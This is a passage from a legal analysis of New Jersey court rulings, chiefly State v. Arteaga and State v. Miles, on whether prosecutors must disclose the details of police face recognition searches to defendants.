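Prosecutors also objected that the records belonged to New York. They relied on State v. Washington (2018), in which a county prosecutor did not have to produce a draft DNA report held by the state police laboratory. But nobody in that case had claimed that the report would help the defendant, and the court accepted that a prosecutor's duty to disclose favourable evidence extends to other agencies' files. Mawla held that the NYPD was part of the prosecution team because it had run the search on request. Prosecutors had also obtained two of the thirteen items from it. They suggested that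 Arteaga subpoena the NYPD for the rest, but Mawla placed the burden on prosecutors because face recognition was "novel and untested".

That last reason will weaken over time. Police in Florida had used face recognition since 2001, and NIST had tested many products. Mawla's narrower point was that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable as evidence, but a single well-argued case could change that. A defendant could rely on the three uses for the records even if the technology were no longer novel.

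The panel sent the case back and instructed the trial judge to order prosecutors to disclose the eleven missing items. The judge could restrict access to sensitive material, inspect it privately first, or hold a hearing on the science. But the panel refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications if prosecutors never produced the records.

### Why Arteaga won and Lynch lost

Lynch and Arteaga both asked for search records before trial, and both trial judges refused. Lynch had to meet the materiality test because he appealed after his conviction. Arteaga appealed before trial, and New Jersey's discovery rule required him to show only that the records were relevant, at least for nonproprietary material. Judge Mawla cited Brady and the right to a fair trial but never found that any particular record would change the outcome.

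The two courts also treated the defendant's lack of knowledge in opposite ways. The Florida judges held it against Lynch that he couldn't show the other candidates resembled him, although he had never seen their photographs. Judge Mawla cited the fact that nobody could assess the records without seeing them as a reason to produce them.

Riley's declaration probably helped too, because Riley could connect the missing records to specific ways the search might have gone wrong. Lynch's lawyers had the testimony of an analyst who didn't know what the software's stars meant. That was a good reason for suspicion, but it gave a court little help in deciding what to order.

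Arteaga might well have lost if he had appealed after a conviction. Two witnesses had picked him out, and the trial judge found that Vasquez-Arias had stood close to the robber in good light. An appeals court applying the Florida court's approach could have upheld the verdict based on those identifications.

### A hollow victory

When the case returned to the trial court, prosecutors said they couldn't obtain the eleven items. New Jersey Monitor reports that this was largely because the search had taken place in another state, outside their jurisdiction and the appeals court's. On appeal, they had argued only that Arteaga should subpoena the records himself. Neither New Jersey Monitor nor Lerer reports that he received any of the items, or says whether the NYPD had refused to provide them.

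Arteaga could have asked the trial judge to penalise the prosecution, but by then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty in return for a sentence he had almost finished serving, and was released in November 2023. He told New Jersey Monitor that he did it for his children. His plea is weak evidence that the software identified the right man, because an innocent father in his position would have had much the same reasons to take the deal. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury heard his alibi or the arguments against the face recognition search.

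Prosecutors didn't appeal, so the decision bound New Jersey's trial courts until the state's Supreme Court narrowed it in 2026. Lerer told New Jersey Monitor in 2024 that compliance was poor and that prosecutors were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the records themselves. But Arteaga said that a stranger hugged him in a courthouse holding cell in the autumn of 2023 and told him he was going home because of the ruling.

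## How much of the ACLU's case did the New Jersey Supreme Court accept in State v. Miles?

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the ACLU that prosecutors can't withhold the basic facts of a face recognition search just because they have other evidence. It refused to make disclosure automatic, and it put off the question of source code. Tybear Miles's case was harder for the defence than Arteaga because police had a nickname, an Instagram account and an address before they ran the search, and people who knew Miles later recognised him on video.

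### The shooting of Ahmad McPherson

On the night of 5 June 2021, someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson on a pavement in Jersey City. A bystander handed police a note saying the shooter had dreadlocks and the last name Collins. The next day, according to Fasciale's opinion for the court, a confidential informant watched street camera footage recorded about two blocks away, four minutes before shots were reported. The informant, who hadn't seen the shooting, recognised two men as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz" and gave police their Instagram usernames. The informant also gave police the name and address of Fat Daddy's ex-girlfriend and identified her car.

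Officer Teddy Roque saved a picture from Fat Daddy's Instagram profile and used it as the probe photo. He ran the search through the New York/New Jersey High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA), a federally funded partnership of police agencies. His report recorded a "positive match" for Miles, which gave police a legal name to go with the nickname. Police later showed Miles's mugshot to the informant, who identified the man in it as Fat Daddy.

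Officers then interviewed Miles's sister, his ex-girlfriend and a man who knew the neighbourhood. Both sides' briefs date these interviews to 9 June, while the opinion puts them two days after the shooting. The two women identified Miles in stills from a grocery shop's camera, recorded about ninety minutes before the killing. The man recognised someone in the shop's video as "Fats" or "Fat Daddy". The ex-girlfriend didn't know whether Miles used that nickname.

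Nobody identified Miles as the gunman, and no camera filmed the shooting. A doorbell camera recorded two shots. A group of men then ran east, and the man with dreadlocks walked west. Prosecutors say he was carrying what looked like a handgun, but the court did not mention this when it described the video. A grand jury charged Miles with murder and two weapons offences.

### Eighth on one list, first on the other

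Prosecutors gave the defence four pages of results, apparently from two searches that each returned ten pictures. Miles ranked eighth on one candidate list, and five different photographs of him filled the first five places on the other.

The second list is bad for Miles because it suggests that he was the man on Instagram. It is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations, though, since a lookalike's mugshots would all tend to score well. The first list is hard to reconcile with a "positive match". Someone may have edited the probe photo or changed the algorithm or database between the searches, but the four pages don't show whether anyone did.

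Miles's lawyer, Silberman (2025), writes in *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles* that prosecutors asked the HIDTA face recognition unit for its records and were told there was "no file". The state police also said they had no record of a request. Prosecutors told the trial judge that they would provide a certification explaining the lack of records within two weeks, but Silberman says they never did. He suspected that they were appealing to avoid admitting that the records had never existed or had been destroyed.

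### The ACLU's bright-line rule

Silberman had asked for the thirteen items from Arteaga, copying the list word for word. In October 2024, the trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce all of them. The appeals court declined to review that order, but the state Supreme Court agreed to review it in March 2025.

The ACLU filed its brief on 28 May 2025 with the ACLU of New Jersey, the Innocence Project and the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience, a non-profit project that researches technologies used in government. They asked the court to uphold the trial judge's order and adopt a bright-line rule, one with no case-by-case exceptions.

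The brief contains two versions of that rule. One requires prosecutors to disclose information about face recognition when police used it to identify the defendant as a suspect, and the other requires disclosure whenever police used it in the investigation. Either would have helped Miles, but the broader version would also cover a search that pointed only to somebody else, which could be very useful to a defendant.

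In much of the brief, the ACLU disputes the idea that strong evidence from other sources makes a face recognition search irrelevant. Prosecutors had told the trial judge that theirs was ultimately an "inevitable discovery" argument. In the law of police searches, that doctrine lets a court admit illegally obtained evidence if police would have found it lawfully anyway. The ACLU replied that the doctrine exists to put evidence before a jury, while prosecutors were using it to keep evidence from the defence. It also argued that Miles was entitled to challenge the investigation police actually carried out. This is persuasive, because a defence lawyer can't cross-examine an officer about an investigation that never happened.

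The identifications by Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend were a bigger problem for the ACLU. It cited the case of Steven Talley in Denver, whose former wife identified him from footage of two bank robberies. An FBI face comparison unit agreed with her, but Talley turned out to have alibis for both robberies. His case shows that someone who knows a suspect well can be wrong, though not how often, and police had found him through anonymous tips. That both women recognised Miles is good evidence that he was outside the grocery shop, but much weaker evidence that he fired the gun an hour and a half later.

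The ACLU also wanted to stop prosecutors from avoiding disclosure by using another agency's system. Its case was stronger on the facts than in Arteaga because a Jersey City officer searched the HIDTA system himself. It argued that a HIDTA has no separate legal existence and belongs to the agencies that run it, citing Milteer v. Navarro County (2024), in which a federal appeals court attributed a HIDTA's actions to a local police agency. The ACLU concluded that the system was part of the prosecution team and that prosecutors had to get its records.

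The brief names DataWorks Plus as the system's developer and links that company's products to three wrongful arrests in Detroit. Without knowing the versions, Miles couldn't tell whether Jersey City had used the same algorithms. The ACLU relied on Pickett, the DNA software case, to argue that a company's trade secrets can't override a defendant's right to a fair trial. It said little about why Miles in particular needed the source code.

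### The case against disclosure

Signorelli (2025) argued for the Hudson County prosecutor in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* that face recognition was merely an investigative tool. According to the brief, the informant's details would have led police to Miles's ex-girlfriend and sister without it. None of the three later witnesses saw a picture from the search, and all knew the man they identified. Prosecutors also wouldn't mention the search at trial, so Signorelli considered its records irrelevant.

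She found some support in two cases from other states, Lynch and People v. Knight (2020). In Knight, a New York trial court held that prosecutors had done enough by handing over the first thirteen photographs from a search, partly because no witness had seen any of them. She also complained, more practically, that some of the thirteen Arteaga items relate to outdated software or don't exist, and that Arteaga gave trial judges little guidance on what to do when prosecutors can't produce them.

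By December 2025 the prosecutor's position had softened. In *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*, a reply to the amicus briefs, Signorelli (2025) accepted that prosecutors should disclose the police report, the probe photo and the candidate list, and pointed out that they already had. The defence could use these to ask officers why they had ignored the other candidates, or why they hadn't pursued the name Collins.

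That answer is fair but incomplete. A lawyer who wants to ask about the pictures ranked above Miles needs to know what the ranks and scores mean, and whether the two searches used the same software. It is also hard to justify calling everything else about the search irrelevant if the candidate list can help the defence.

Signorelli's best technical point came from a separate brief by Michael King, a biometrics expert. King thought the source code and the list of facial measurements wouldn't be particularly useful, because people can't readily interpret the neural networks in current products.

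The state Attorney General took a middle position, conceding, according to Fasciale, that prosecutors should disclose which image police searched with, what matches they got and the general context. This information is easy to produce and more likely to matter. A defendant who wanted the software's "inner workings" would have to show a "strong need".

The police chiefs focused on proprietary information. Gagliardi, Disler and Reilly (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, accepted that defendants could find out how police had used a search and whether it had returned other people. They wanted source code disclosed only if the defendant showed a particularized need, with evidence of an intolerable risk of misidentification. They warned that small police departments lack the staff to answer large technical requests, and that software companies might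 stop selling to police if courts could make them reveal their code.

They also compared face recognition to a confidential informant, whose identity New Jersey law usually protects. The comparison doesn't work very well, because informants may face retaliation if they are named, while a software company's risk is commercial and a protective order can reduce much of it. The proposed test is also somewhat circular, since a defendant may need technical information to show that the risk of misidentification was high. The concern about small departments is more serious, at least for records that only the vendor holds.

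### A minimum, without a checklist

The court heard argument on 30 March 2026 (the clerk's syllabus misprints the year as 2025). Dillon Reisman of the ACLU of New Jersey argued for the ACLU and its co-signers. On 24 June the seven justices ruled unanimously.

Fasciale wrote that the lower courts had applied Arteaga mechanically. The Arteaga judges had ordered thirteen items because of that case's particular facts, and a "rigid thirteen-item checklist" wouldn't suit every defendant. But on Miles's facts, prosecutors had to disclose information identifying the face recognition tools and materials, and information about how police had used them. Fasciale generalized beyond Miles in one sentence, writing that "such basic information will, in most cases, constitute the minimum necessary" to protect the right to a fair trial.

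The court gave much the same reasons as the appeals court in Arteaga, but they carry different weight in this case. The records are least useful for attacking the identifications, because the sister and ex-girlfriend never saw the mugshot, although the informant did. They are much more useful for criticising the investigation, because the defence could ask why police had two nicknames and two Instagram accounts but apparently obtained a mugshot only of Miles.

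The other candidates matter mainly because one of them, rather than Miles, might be Fat Daddy. If prosecutors are right that Fat Daddy fired the shots, that person would be the killer. The relatives' identifications make it less likely that Fat Daddy was someone else, but Miles didn't have to show that this was likely in order to get discovery.

The opinion sorts some of the thirteen items by number and describes others only in general terms.

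| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Software name, maker and version (1); NIST results (5); edited probe photos (7); scoring scale (9); analyst's report and notes (12); analyst's name and training (13) |
| Already partly supplied | Database photo with its rank or score (8); candidate list (10) |
| Withheld for now | Source code (2) |
| Not listed by number | Facial measurements (3); error rates (4); original probe photo (6); database details (11) |

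Even for the items the court ordered disclosed, the wording is looser than a normal list of orders. Fasciale wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" that prosecutors wouldn't have to produce items 1, 12 and 13, and that disclosure "should include" items 5, 7 and 9.

Of the unnumbered items, the original probe photo is the easiest to resolve, because the opinion expressly requires prosecutors to turn it over. They must also disclose key measures of performance, including public documents about error rates, but it is unclear whether that includes a company's unpublished tests. The order covers "information as to the database", which surely includes its name and probably its size. That wording does not settle whether prosecutors must also disclose the privacy policy or the rules for deleting photographs. The opinion does not rule separately on facial measurements, which a company might well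 claim are proprietary.

### Why the source code had to wait

The court reversed the order for source code and similar proprietary information "without prejudice", so Miles can ask again. The trial judge had skipped both steps of the Pickett test, good cause and particularized need, and treated Arteaga as if it entitled every defendant to the code.

Miles also had no expert declaration of his own. The Public Defender's office gave the justices the declaration from Arteaga, but it concerned a New York police search and couldn't show what was wrong with the search in Miles's case. At oral argument, Silberman said of the source code, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." It would have been surprising if the court had ordered disclosure after that.

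The refusal probably does Miles little harm. If King is right, an expert would learn more from the software's version and test results, which prosecutors now have to provide, than from its code. This information may also help an expert explain why the code is necessary after all. On remand, prosecutors should still have to show good cause for secrecy before Miles has to prove his need.

### How close the ACLU came

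The court granted Miles most of the information the ACLU wanted him to have and accepted much of the ACLU's argument for disclosure. It didn't let prosecutors avoid disclosure by promising not to use face recognition at trial or by pointing to other identifications. Its phrase "in most cases" creates a fairly strong presumption of disclosure, but prosecutors can still argue for exceptions, which a bright-line rule would have prevented.

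The court did not rule on the ACLU's argument about the prosecution team. It ordered "the State" to produce the material without discussing whether HIDTA's files count as the State's. Signorelli had objected that amici can't raise issues the parties haven't raised. That may be why the court didn't address the question, but it gave no reason. The omission could cause trouble because two agencies had already reported having no records.

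Some of the information should be available anyway. Officer Roque ran the search himself, so Jersey City police can presumably say what training he had and ask him what he did. Software versions and settings from 2021 may be harder to recover.

### What happens if prosecutors can't comply

The court left the remedy to the trial judge's discretion. New Jersey's discovery rule lets a judge postpone a trial, exclude evidence that a party failed to disclose, or make another suitable order. Prosecutors don't plan to use the search results, so excluding them would be no punishment. Excluding the relatives' identifications would hurt the prosecution badly, but the appeals court in Arteaga refused to order anything like it in advance. A judge could also let the defence tell jurors that the records are missing.

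A court can dismiss charges in an extreme case. In United States v. Delisfort (2025), the Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld a military judge's decision to dismiss charges after the government failed to disclose information about a face recognition search in time. The ACLU cited the case in its Miles brief, emphasising the judge's finding that the defence had to reveal its trial strategy to prove the violation.

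In Signorelli's account, the case looks less like a precedent for Miles. The Army prosecutors had no identification apart from the face recognition search, never handed over the other candidates, and tried to use the result at trial without calling the person who had run the search. They also produced surveillance footage just before trial. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the government could bring the charges again. A New Jersey judge would need a good reason to dismiss a case in which prosecutors had tried to comply and had several witnesses.

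A defendant who has already been convicted usually has to seek a new trial, as Lynch did. The Public Justice Center's *Prosecutors should disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025) describes an amicus brief that the centre filed in Johnson v. State, in Maryland's appeals court, with a defence lawyers' association and the Baltimore Action Legal Team. The brief argues that prosecutors often violate Brady by failing to disclose face recognition searches adequately. The ACLU is not known to have filed in Johnson or Delisfort.

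### Reactions and new bills

Reisman called the Miles decision "a major victory for civil liberties" in a statement from the ACLU of New Jersey. He described it as one of the first rulings of its kind from a state's highest court, according to *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026). "Major victory" fairly describes the result for defendants, although he doesn't mention the source code or the rejected checklist in the quoted remarks.

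Like the ACLU, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) celebrated the ruling. Its *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) presents the decision as agreeing with the brief EPIC had filed with two other groups. Fasciale praised that brief and the Public Defender's for explaining how the technology works. He didn't single out the ACLU's brief, so its influence is difficult to measure.

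The case went back to the trial court, and there seem to have been no public reports by early December 2026 of what prosecutors had produced or whether the judge had imposed a remedy. Meanwhile, state legislators have taken up police use of face recognition and other AI, but their bills are at an early stage. According to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026), the sponsors want to learn how police use the technology before they decide what limits to set.
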